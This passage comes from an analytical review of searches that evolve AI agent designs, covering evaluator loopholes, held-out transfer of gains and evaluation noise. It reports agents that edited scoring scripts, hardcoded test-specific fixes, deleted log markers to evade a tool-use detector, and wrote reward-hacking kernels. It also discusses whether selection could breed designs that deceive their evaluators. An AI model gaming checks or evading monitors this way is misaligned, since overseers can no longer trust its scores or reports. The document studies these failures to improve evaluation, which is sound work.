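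The most common exploit was in PRISM and won 18% of the runs. It didn't distort the comparison because the logs already recorded one extra number for each program, the share of requests it served, which let Oved and colleagues exclude programs that served too few. Without that filter, picking the best of many runs would have selected one of these programs under all three methods.

The two mathematical tasks served as controls. Circle packing involves arranging circles in a square, and the Heilbronn problem involves placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Both evaluators check the submitted arrangement directly. For example, the Heilbronn evaluator rejects any answer with a point outside the triangle. None of the 240 runs on these tasks ended on an exploit, although the proposer and the search methods were the same as in the other tasks.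 The Heilbronn problem also produced the only large real gains from evolution, of 23 to 28% at equal token budgets. On the other 12 pairings, evolution did at most 5% better or slightly worse.

Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Google's gemini-2.5-flash as the proposer. This time all 118 winning schedulers placed every transaction, but three Cloudcast winners still had false prices. There were too few scheduling exploits to tell whether Gemini was less prone to them. If three exploits were distributed at random among the 238 winners from both models, all three would come from gpt-5-mini about 13% of the time.

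### Agent designs with perfect scores and insecure code

Whole agent designs give the proposer more to change than a single program does. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved coding agents whose code had to be both functional and secure. On SecRepoBench, one of their two main benchmarks, the evaluator runs ordinary tests on the finished code and then tries a known attack against it. They searched on 30 tasks and held out another 60. The starting design met both requirements on 46.7% of the search tasks.

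In one variant of the search, the proposer could read the grader's raw error output, and the search accepted any new design whose functional pass rate did not fall. This variant reached 100% for both functionality and security on the search tasks. Yu and colleagues inspected what the winning design had done and found that its code was not secure.

The search reached this result without tampering with the grader. Every evaluation ran in an isolated container with no network access and no held-out tasks. The system also copied the scoring files before each edit and restored them afterwards. Yu and colleagues attribute the result to the acceptance rule, which relied on scores from the same tasks the proposer was working on.

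That explanation seems incomplete. The variant changed both the feedback and the acceptance rule, so we can't tell from it which change mattered. The acceptance rule was also based only on functionality, so it would not by itself drive the security score up to 100%, although security did count in the final choice of design, which goes by the lower of the two scores. The raw error output is at least as likely a cause, since the proposer could learn from it what a design had to do to get past each attack. The account of the case doesn't explain how insecure code survived those attacks, so the exact loophole is unclear.

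Yu and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on the same tasks, with functionality and security combined into one reward. It repeatedly produced designs that hard-coded bug types from the search tasks. One treated every bug as a read past the end of a memory buffer, reached through UTF-8 decoding code. Another contained a series of fixes that assumed the bug was always a write past the end, and a third assumed a particular mistake in allocating memory. Each assumption was right often enough on the search tasks for the design to be accepted.

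These designs raised the security score by 20 points on the search tasks but retained 0% of that gain on held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. On the other benchmark, BaxBench, the Darwin Gödel Machine gained 10.7 points in the search and retained 3.6 of them, or 34%, on held-out tasks. These percentages are rough because the task sets are small. Each BaxBench set has 28 tasks, so 3.6 points is a single task, and one more success on SecRepoBench's 30 unfamiliar tasks would have changed 0% to 17%. The hardcoded assumptions are better evidence than the percentages because they explain why the gain would not transfer.

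Unlike the empty list, a hardcoded design may really fix the bugs it is tested on. The loophole is that the chosen tasks reward a narrow set of repairs as if they showed general skill. Harmony Harness has a step that finds hardcoded assumptions and rewrites them in general terms, and Yu and colleagues saw no hardcoded designs in its runs.

They also ran a search with the protections deliberately removed, so that the agent could write to the files used to score it. The agent edited the scoring script, and the run's reported scores were then 100% on every measure. They warn that the published code of Meta-Harness has no hard constraint protecting those files, so anyone who runs it has to add protection from outside the code.

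Zhang and colleagues reported a milder case when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. Their detector relied on special markers in the agent's logs, and one candidate got past it by removing the code that logged the markers. The researchers had told the candidate to leave the markers alone and had hidden the checking functions from it.

### How often tests accept wrong code

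These exploits all depended on a gap in the evaluator, and such gaps are common in the tests that developers use to score and train coding agents. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for gaps in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine's headline result. For each task, Rajan gave a language model the problem, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and asked it to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran the patches and compared their behaviour with that of the correct fix on further inputs.

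Claude Sonnet 4 got a wrong patch past the tests on 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4%. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8% of them, averaged over three runs, and on 32.0% when it could not see the correct fix. Some of the patches were blatant, such as one that set security options only for the exact file names in the test.

Other patches are harder to judge, because code that differs from the official fix may be a valid alternative. If only patches that behave differently on an input mentioned in the problem description are counted, the rates drop to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The first version of the study, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. Rajan lowered the figure after finding that the model had submitted the correct fix on three of the 14 supposedly exploitable tasks. The sample is also narrow, because the 49 tasks come from only two of the benchmark's 12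 code repositories.

These rates show what the tests would let through if a model tried to beat them. Wrong solutions are much rarer among ordinary attempts. Rajan examined 873 passing patches from the data used to train an open coding agent, and 169 of them (19.4%) gave a different answer from the correct fix on a case in the problem description. A language model reviewed those 169 and judged 60 to be wrong, which is 6.9% of the 873. Of 1,344 passing patches from the leading models on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, 12 (0.9%) were confirmed wrong. Both counts depend on models' judgments, and the DeepSWE count is a lower bound.

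Some of the wrong patches in the training data look like deliberate cheating. One detected the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a stored table. Another skipped the exact path that the test checked.

These wrong passes matter to a search over agent designs if some designs get more of them than others, and the differences can be large. Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for 28 of the 49 tasks in one of its runs. Agents in 134 public submissions passed those 28 tasks 63.5% of the time anyway, so a design that exploited all 28 would score about 21 points more than an average submission on the full set. That is similar to the lead that the luckiest of 1,000 candidates had in the worked example.

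Some kinds of evaluator are much harder to exploit. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results such as fitted parameters and proofs, an agent had up to an hour per task to find a way past the grader. It failed on all 61 tasks that finished. But when Rajan corrupted correct outputs in known ways, 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table. An agent's failure to get past a grader therefore doesn't rule out a loophole that a long search might find.

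Developers keep finding such flaws while they train. In the training run described in *Avalon-M1* (2026), the team merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training tasks. One public set of coding tasks revealed the correct solution in the repository's version history, and another left reference solutions on a branch the agent could open. Many of the fixes repaired tasks that were merely broken, so 305 is not a count of loopholes. The team had audited the environments before training began, but says they were only really tested when increasingly capable agents started trying to maximise reward.

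### Does an exploit need an intention?

An exploit's form isn't enough to tell whether anything intended it. GenProg's random mutations deleted the answer files, and Yu and colleagues' agent edited the scoring script. Both changes produced undeserved perfect scores, but only the agent could have understood what the files were for. The published account describes the agent's edit but not its reasons.

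The other cases are harder to read as deliberate. The audit by Oved and colleagues examined programs and scores, so it can't show whether gpt-5-mini noticed that 297 transactions were missing. The Darwin Gödel Machine candidate that removed the log markers did break an instruction, but it could not see the code that used those markers, so it may not have known exactly what the change would do.

Hardcoding can happen without dishonesty. A proposer that reads many logs of the same type of memory error may reasonably conclude that its agents have to fix that error. Yu and colleagues ran into this when they set up a language model to screen edits for overfitting. They withhold the record of failed tasks from the model because any edit that addresses a real failure can be made to sound principled, and a judge that sees the failures ends up accepting every edit.

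Akhbari analyzes exploits without considering intent. He lists examples from the Automated Alignment Researcher, a system in which language-model agents look for better ways to train other models. Some agents ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. Others submitted both possible labels for a held-out example and compared the scores to learn which was right. Although the second exploit seems deliberate, Akhbari attributes both to weaknesses in the evaluator, which accepted scores from a single seed and returned information that revealed the answers. The remedy is to close those gaps, regardless of what the agents intended.

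Good evidence supports this view. Random mutation finds the same kinds of exploit as language models, and in the audit by Oved and colleagues, the same proposer and methods produced no exploits when the evaluator checked answers properly. The view is also practical, since a developer can fix a test without first settling the question of a model's intent.

But with the same tests and instructions, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on more than twice as many tasks as Sonnet 4. Rajan concludes that an exploit rate reflects both the tests and the attacker. A stronger proposer could therefore raise a search's exploit rate on the same tests, even if it is only trying to get a better score.

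Closing the gaps is also difficult. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known exploits, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. In one run, another model reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks before SWE-bench Pro V2 came out, but Rajan still found exploits on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

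### Does selection favour deception?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, make the stronger claim that evolution will specifically favor designs that deceive their evaluators. They argue that a safe design performs worse because of its precautions, while an openly unsafe one fails the safety check. A design that looks safe during evaluation and behaves unsafely afterwards avoids both problems, so over many generations the search should produce designs that deceive evaluators more effectively.

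Lin and colleagues call this "an empirically observed phenomenon", but the evidence they cite comes from a different process. Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat during training went on to behave badly in other ways, including pretending to be aligned. That training changed the model's weights, which a search over agent designs leaves fixed.

Lin and colleagues' own experiments don't fill the gap. They fed 40 malicious inputs to Hermes, an open-source agent framework that turns its experience into new skills. All 40 attacks persisted when they came in through the framework's self-improvement process. In the case they present as deceptive evolution, a module that approves new skills checked their format and documentation but not what they did, so a malicious skill could pass if those were in order. This is a serious security hole, but the researchers wrote the malicious content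 themselves. No search selected a deceptive design over an honest one, so the claim is still a conjecture for agent designs.

The reasoning also doesn't explain why a search would favor a design that is safe only during the evaluation over one that is always safe. Precautions lower the first design's performance during the evaluation too, so it scores no higher. To gain an advantage, it would have to distinguish the safety test from the performance test and drop its precautions only in the performance test. Otherwise, it would have an advantage only if the search also rewarded what it does after the evaluation.

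An older experiment shows that selection can produce something very like deception when such a reward exists. Charles Ofria was studying how digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) cope with high mutation rates, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his system paused to measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

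According to Lehman and colleagues, replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Giving the test the same random inputs as the normal environment helped, but the organisms then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

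Deceptive behaviour does not require intentions, since these organisms had none. But unlike in the agent searches described so far, faster replication was an advantage in the normal environment, and the test served only to remove the fast replicators. In those agent searches, the evaluator's score alone decides whether a design survives, so a design gains nothing from what it does outside the evaluation. A search that ranked agents by their results in live use, and used a separate safety test to remove the dangerous ones, would be much closer to Ofria's set-up.

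## Do the gains of selected agents carry over to tasks outside the search?

If ranking by score mostly rewards luck and loopholes, a winning design should lose much of its lead on tasks outside the search. Researchers tested this many times in 2026, using new tasks from the same benchmark, a different benchmark, or a different model inside the winning design. The results range from clear losses to large gains. Much of this variation seems to come from how good the starting design was and which score the search used to rank designs.

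### A flat result on Terminal-Bench

Wang and colleagues split the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the winner and 34 for testing. Averaged over three models, the evolved designs solved 63.2% of the test tasks, the same as the starting design. The score rose 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, did not change with GPT-5.4 and fell 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts, so a difference of 1.4 points is about one attempt.

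They conclude that the search found task-specific shortcuts and is prone to severe overfitting, but their numbers are weak support for that. The search ran for only five rounds, with one attempt per task. In a separate experiment on all 89 tasks, it raised the solve rate on the tasks it was searching on from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little gain that could fail to carry over to other tasks. Even that gain could be noise, because the unchanged starting design scored 59.4% with GPT-5.4 mini in one experiment and 56.9% in another. The flat result shows that five rounds of editing didn't help on this benchmark, but it is little evidence about a search that ranks a hundred candidates or more.

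Wang and colleagues also suggest two reasons why there was little to gain. The models already do well on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because their developers trained them for it, and a shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

They got much better results on games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules. They compared agents that could rewrite their own design with agents that spent the same budget refining their play with a fixed design. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, which scores agents by how efficiently they play compared with people, rewriting the design raised the score from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. On five games from EdgeBench, which gave each agent 12 hours, the gains were 13% and 8.5%. However, these experiments adapted a separate design to each game and took the best score reached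 in that game, so they show that rewriting a design can improve results on a hard task but don't test whether the new design works on another one.

### Where the gains on search tasks come from

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, took winning designs apart to see what had raised their scores. They ran three search methods in 25 combinations of method, benchmark and model. For each winner $h$ they built two controls. One was the starting design with as much computation as the winner used, $h_0^+$, for example by taking a majority vote over several attempts. The other was the winner with any benchmark-specific shortcuts disabled, $h^-$. The total gain over the starting design $h_0$ then splits into three parts:

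$$S(h)-S(h_0)=\underbrace{S(h)-S(h^-)}_{\text{shortcuts}}+\underbrace{S(h_0^+)-S(h_0)}_{\text{extra computation}}+\underbrace{S(h^-)-S(h_0^+)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The search-set gain was statistically significant in 21 of the 25 combinations. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on real improvement, because the language model that looked for shortcuts and the person who checked its work may have missed some.

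The share of the gain due to shortcuts varied widely around the averages, depending on the benchmark. Shortcuts explained nearly all of the gain from Meta-Harness on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and most of the gain on LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. On SWE-bench, which of the four is most like the tasks used in most agent searches, the audit found no shortcuts in four of the five significant cases. In the fifth, they made up 23% of the gain.

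Yet two of those four SWE-bench winners did worse than the starting design on held-out tasks. A likely reason is that luck inflated their scores during the search. The significance test compares the winner with the starting design as if the search had tried nothing else, so it doesn't correct for picking the highest of many noisy scores. A code audit can't detect this inflation because it comes from how the winner was selected.

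Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 cases. It was less than half as large in 8 cases and negative in 4. Choosing the winner by its score on a separate validation set raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 Meta-Harness searches and lowered it in the other 6.

On ALFWorld, the winners did almost as well on the test games as on the search games, which looks like a success by this measure. But the design the search produced for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, never calls the model. It is a 503-line program with a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The test games included chores and rooms that Ding and colleagues had withheld from the search. The program still worked, probably because the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, already had information about the benchmark.

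Every split of LiveMath has the same flaw. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and that option was the right answer all 21 times. All three search methods found the pattern. One winning design with the 0.8B model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had this kind of option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its gain carried over to new questions, but it came from this loophole. A held-out set from the same source exposes luck and memorised answers, but it can miss a flaw shared by the whole benchmark.

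### Weak starting designs leave more to gain

Fresh tasks can also confirm that a search worked. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) had five language models improve agent designs on four benchmarks, then measured the gains on test tasks that the models could not reach during the search. It reports each gain as a share of the distance between the starting score and a perfect one. Three of the four starting designs worked, and on those benchmarks 25 of the 30 average gains exceeded the estimated noise. Claude Opus 5 closed about 60% of the distance on OfficeQA, a test of document research. On Terminal-Bench, where Wang and colleagues had found no gain, it closed 18% or 29%, depending on the coding tool it used.

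The two studies differ in their models and budgets, among other things. The starting designs in HarnessOpt-Bench were also deliberately crude, so some of the gains that carried over may come from engineering that any competent developer would have added.

An experiment without selection supports that reading. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let models rewrite their own 49-line design five times, using fresh tasks from five benchmarks each time. The system accepted any new version that ran, whatever its score. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol still gained about 5 points each, and GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, which could be noise.

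The GPT-5.6 Sol design also gained an average of 12.5 points across five benchmarks not used in the search. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90. The starting design had no limit on the length of command output, so a broad search could overflow the model's input and end the run. The evolved design truncated long outputs. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

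These gains carried over because the fault was general, and the search didn't need to rank anything to find it. But Xu also found that a search without ranking can make an agent worse. GPT-5.6 Luna added code that deletes old messages when a conversation gets long. The code deleted things the agent needed, including users' requests, so runs got longer. The model treated the longer runs as pointless repetition and made the code delete even more. Its final design scored 9.2 points below the starting one on held-out tasks. A search that compared scores would probably have rejected those edits, because selection removes obviously harmful changes even though it can also inflate scores.

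### Moving a design to another benchmark

A strong starting design is harder to improve because there are more successes to break. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, make this exact. If the starting design solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and the new one fixes a share $r$ of the failures but breaks a share $q$ of the successes, the solve rate changes by

$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,q.$$

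The change is positive only if $q$ is less than $r(1-p)/p$. At $p=0.3$, a new design can break successes at more than twice the rate at which it fixes failures and the change can still be positive. At $p=0.732$, it must break successes at less than 37% of the rate at which it fixes failures.

The second figure is from their own experiment. They gave four search methods the same starting design, the same model (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and the same records of past runs on 100 coding tasks. They then tested the resulting designs on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark that shares no repositories with those tasks. The table gives fixes and breakages as percentages of all test runs. Small differences are due to rounding.

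| Method | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | +3.2 |

Meta-Harness had gained 2.0 points on the tasks it searched. All four methods fixed about the same number of failures, but they differed in how many successes they broke. If Meta-Harness had started from a solve rate of 30%, and had fixed the same share of failures and broken the same share of successes, it would have gained about 26 points instead of losing 4. The apparent benefit of a search can therefore vary greatly with the starting solve rate.

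TransHarness, the researchers' own method, is the only one of the four with a sizeable gain, and it doesn't rank candidates by rerunning them on tasks. It compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, writes advice and a trigger for when to give it, and has a model reject advice that depends on the original solution. That fits the argument that ranking is the problem, but the methods differ in many other ways, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain includes zero (−2.4 to 8.8 points). When Xia and colleagues built the design from 25 or 50 tasks instead of 100, it did worse than the starting design.

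Some of the fixes and breakages in the table would appear even if the agent had not changed. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a different kind of self-improvement, in which a model trains its weights on its own answers. They ran a model without this training twice on 200 mathematics problems, with settings meant to remove randomness. In the second run, it seemed to have learned to solve 6 new problems and forgotten 9 others. Most such changes came from the way the server batches requests. A count of repaired tasks should therefore be compared with the count from rerunning the old agent unchanged. On average, this variation adds equally to fixes and breakages, so it makes the net change noisier but does not bias it.

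Yu and colleagues also found that a Meta-Harness design could score below the starting design on a benchmark it was not evolved on. The design evolved on SecRepoBench scored 39.3% on BaxBench, against 42.9% for the starting design, a difference of one task. The design evolved on BaxBench scored 36.7% on SecRepoBench, against 46.7% for the starting design, a difference of three tasks. Their own system keeps general advice separate from benchmark-specific fixes and loads only the general advice on a new benchmark. It gained 14 and 23 points on the same two transfers.

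Changing the model inside a design seems to reduce its gains less. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports a design evolved with GPT-5.4 on 50 SWE-bench tasks. When run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the design beat a basic starting design by 3.4 points on the 450 tasks outside the search. On the 50 search tasks the gain was 8 points, or four tasks, so some of the design may be specific to those tasks. *SelfSearch* (2026) reports gains of 1.6 to 4.2 points from four such model changes on SWE-bench Verified.

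Some held-out results don't measure a gain. *DarwinX* (2026) evolved a design on 94 tasks, and the design then solved 28 of 41 new ones, while Anthropic's Claude Code solved 27 with the same model. The design was competitive with a good product, but it led by only one task, and comparing it with a different agent doesn't show how much the search contributed.

An agent's gains can also depend on test conditions other than the tasks, such as the order in which they appear. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and read them before later ones. The study didn't involve a search over designs, so it is not evidence about selection. With one of the two note-taking methods, the agent gained 1.5 points on the WebArena benchmark when the tasks came in their usual order, though the gain was not statistically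 significant. When the tasks were shuffled, it lost 4.5 points. The usual order, which users' requests won't follow, starts with easier tasks, and this probably lets the agent collect good notes before it needs them.

### AIDE² and its four outside benchmarks

The strongest evidence against the argument comes from AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues used to improve a research agent. The agent edits code, such as a program that trains a model, to improve its score on some measure. It gets a public score for each attempt and returns one solution when its budget runs out. The search grades the agent by how well its solutions perform on private data withheld from the agent, averaged over a set of tasks.

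In an eight-day run, the search produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from the starting agent's 0.703 to 0.778. An agent the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final grade is probably somewhat inflated because the search picked the highest of many noisy grades, so the researchers also tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search, under the same limits for each. The table gives scores and standard errors for the starting agent, the best agents after 47 and 85 steps, and the human-built agent.

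| Benchmark | Start | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

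The gains over the starting agent are too large and too consistent to be luck. The weather result stands out because nothing in the search involved physics, whereas the first three benchmarks cover kinds of work that the search also used. However, the weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The gain on ALE-Bench also held when the agent used either of two stronger models, but on MLE-Bench the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, did about as well with the old design as with the new one.

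Between steps 47 and 85 the search accepted two more rewrites. Each had a higher grade than the last, but of the four outside benchmarks only ALE-Bench clearly improved. This is consistent with the early rewrites fixing general faults and some of the later gains being specific to the search tasks or due to luck, but the standard errors are too large to be sure.

The changes also help explain why so much of the gain carried over. The starting agent pasted its whole history into every prompt. Replacing that history with a short summary made the final agent's prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run. The starting agent also always built on its best attempt so far, while the final one spread its effort over several strategies. Like the overflowing outputs in Xu's experiment, these weaknesses would hold an agent back on almost any long task.

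It is less clear that the search made the agent better at running searches. Srikanth and colleagues compared the step-47 agent with the human-built agent as the one running the outer search. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. Zhang and colleagues had a more encouraging result with DGM-Hyperagents. Agents carried over from earlier searches improved faster at grading Olympiad-level mathematics than the initial agent did. Those agents went through another 200 iterations in the new domain, so the earlier searches had provided a better starting point for a new search.

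### Gaming the selection score and gaming a task

AIDE² also seemed to make its agents reward hack less when writing GPU programs (kernels), a task the search had not used. Srikanth and colleagues measured this on KernelBench, where an agent sees how fast each kernel it writes runs in isolation. They then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation, but either kept less than half of that speedup in training or crashed. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the human-built agent.

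This need not contradict the claim that selection concentrates exploits, because "gaming" can mean two things here. A design can exploit the score that the search uses to select it, as the LiveMath designs did when they always picked the same kind of option. An agent can also exploit a task it is given later, for instance by writing a kernel that is only fast in the test. The KernelBench experiment measured how the agent behaved on its tasks, not whether the grade overstated the agent's ability.

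Selection can make one of these worse while improving the other, because the agent and the search use different scores. Suppose one agent's solutions average 90 on the public score and 60 on private data, and another's average 80 and 70. A search that ranks by the public score keeps the first agent. AIDE² ranks by the private score, so it would keep the second. Each agent has a fixed budget, and any part it uses to raise only the public score does not improve its grade. The search therefore favours agents that overfit their tasks less, even if this is not an explicit goal.

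Across three AIDE² runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score but lost to it on the private one. A search that ranked by the public score might have accepted many of them, though some of these reversals will have been due to chance, since both scores are noisy.

The private grade still has errors, and ranking a hundred candidates by it favours those it scores too highly. The grade was hidden from the agent under test, but the proposer read the grades of earlier agents before writing the next one, so it could in principle have learned what the grade overrated.

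If a search ranks agents by a score that the agents can see and exploit, the two kinds of gaming reinforce each other. An agent that is good at finding gaps in tests then scores higher, and it may exploit similar gaps in new tasks. Many searches over coding agents are closer to this case, since they select by the pass rate on tests whose results the proposer also reads.

The fall in reward hacking is promising, but the rates rest on just 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program, so 55% and 32% are 21 and 12 pairings. If the pairings were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 15. The lead over the human-built agent is three pairings. All the selected agents also come from a single lineage. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, but the published tests of reward hacking and outside performance cover only the first run.

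The measure is also imperfect because a kernel might lose its speedup in training for reasons unrelated to gaming, such as differently shaped inputs. A low rate isn't always a good sign either, since an agent that never sped anything up would have a rate of zero.

We also don't know what caused the fall, because Srikanth and colleagues did not test the changes separately. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will score the solution and that robust approaches are better, which seems a plausible cause. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit by adding one sentence to a prompt. The new search strategy might also have helped, since an agent that doesn't always build on its top-scoring attempt optimises less strongly for a flawed score. A third change, a penalty on attempts with unusually high scores, can be ruled out for the replayed runs because it never changed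 which attempt the agent picked.

They also point out that AIDE² repaired a broken scorer rather than exploiting it. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the scoring script for all the others, and the final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, but it would also have raised the agent's own grade whenever one case failed, and a search that ranks by grade would favour it for that reason alone. It is therefore poor evidence that selection favours honest changes. The patch also shows that a candidate's code could affect how the evaluator scored it, which is the same kind of access an exploit would need.

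## How does evaluation noise change the risk?

Most of the searches described so far compare designs on between a dozen and two hundred tasks, few enough that a lead of several points can be luck. The optimizer's curse describes a single choice among noisy scores, but a search makes such a choice in every round, usually on the same tasks, and builds the next candidates on the winner.

Hu and Tang studied how evaluation noise affects loops that edit a written instruction, which is much simpler than an agent. The instruction tells a model how to do one kind of task. In each round, a Qwen model sees the current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a fixed selection set and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance.

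### A model of one round

In their model, the measured gain of rewrite $k$ over the incumbent has three parts:

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k.$$

$\Delta_k$ is the real change in solve rate, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ across rewrites. The error $c$ is the same for every rewrite in a round because the loop compares them all with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those tasks, all four rewrites look better than they are. The error $\eta_k$ is specific to each rewrite and has standard deviation $e_\eta$. $\Delta_k$, $c$ and $\eta_k$ are independent and normally distributed, and each round uses new tasks.

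The best-looking of $K$ rewrites then overstates its real gain by an average of

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}}+\mathbb{E}[c],$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for 16. On new tasks the shared error averages zero, so the second term disappears. The first term grows with the number of rewrites and with the error particular to each, and it shrinks when the rewrites really differ in quality.

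Suppose the real effects have a standard deviation of 7 points, as in several of their settings, and the particular error has a standard deviation of 8 points on 16 tasks, near the top of the range they measured. The winner's measured gain is then about 6 points too high. With 256 tasks, the standard deviation of the particular error falls to 2 points and the overstatement to 0.6.

Accepting only the rewrites that seem to help adds to the bias. If a rewrite is 5 points worse than the incumbent and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, it will look better about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain is on average 7.6 points too high.

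The model does well on average. Across 72 cases where a loop accepted a change in its first round, the model predicted overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 tasks, and the observed overstatements were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1. In individual settings, its predictions were sometimes wrong by several points.

### How a loop can get worse while reporting gains

Now suppose that every rewrite is 2 points worse than the incumbent. The loop tests one per round on new tasks, and the noise in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 5 points. About 34% of the rewrites will still look better, by 3.3 points on average, and the loop will accept them. After 20 rounds, it will have accepted about seven rewrites. The gains in its log will add up to 23 points, but true performance will have fallen by about 14.

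Trying more rewrites per round makes this worse. With four rewrites and independent errors, the loop accepts a rewrite in 82% of rounds and loses 1.6 points per round instead of 0.7. Hu and Tang prove that, in general, performance falls by $|\mu|p$ per round if the loop accepts a change with probability $p$. They assume that rewrites stay equally harmful however bad the current instruction gets. In a real loop, the decline would probably slow, since a bad instruction is easier to improve.

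Harmful proposals are common in practice. In runs where every rewrite was also scored on 600 held-out items, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. Only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting, and their average effect was between −0.2 and −13.5 points.

### What happened in the pre-registered runs

To test the predictions, the researchers wrote down five hypotheses, then ran a new set of loops in four settings with eight random seeds each. TREC contains questions to sort by answer type, Banking77 contains customer messages to sort by intent, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The table shows the results of greedy acceptance, in points. Inflation is the final incumbent's selection score minus its held-out score.

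| Model and task | Inflation, 16 tasks | Inflation, 256 tasks | Held-out gain, 16 tasks | Held-out gain, 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The loops' final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 tasks and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This decrease was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance.

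A larger selection set also produced better instructions on TREC, but not detectably better ones on GSM8K. A likely reason is that less noise helps a loop only if there are good rewrites to select, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points on GSM8K.

The predicted harm did not replicate. Greedy loops on Banking77 lost 5.4 points in an earlier exploratory study with three seeds, but in the pre-registered runs they ended only 0.6 points below the starting instruction (standard error 0.7), and half of the seeds lost nothing. The loops' selection scores still rose by 12.5 points, so noise in these runs mostly produced false signs of progress rather than worse performance.

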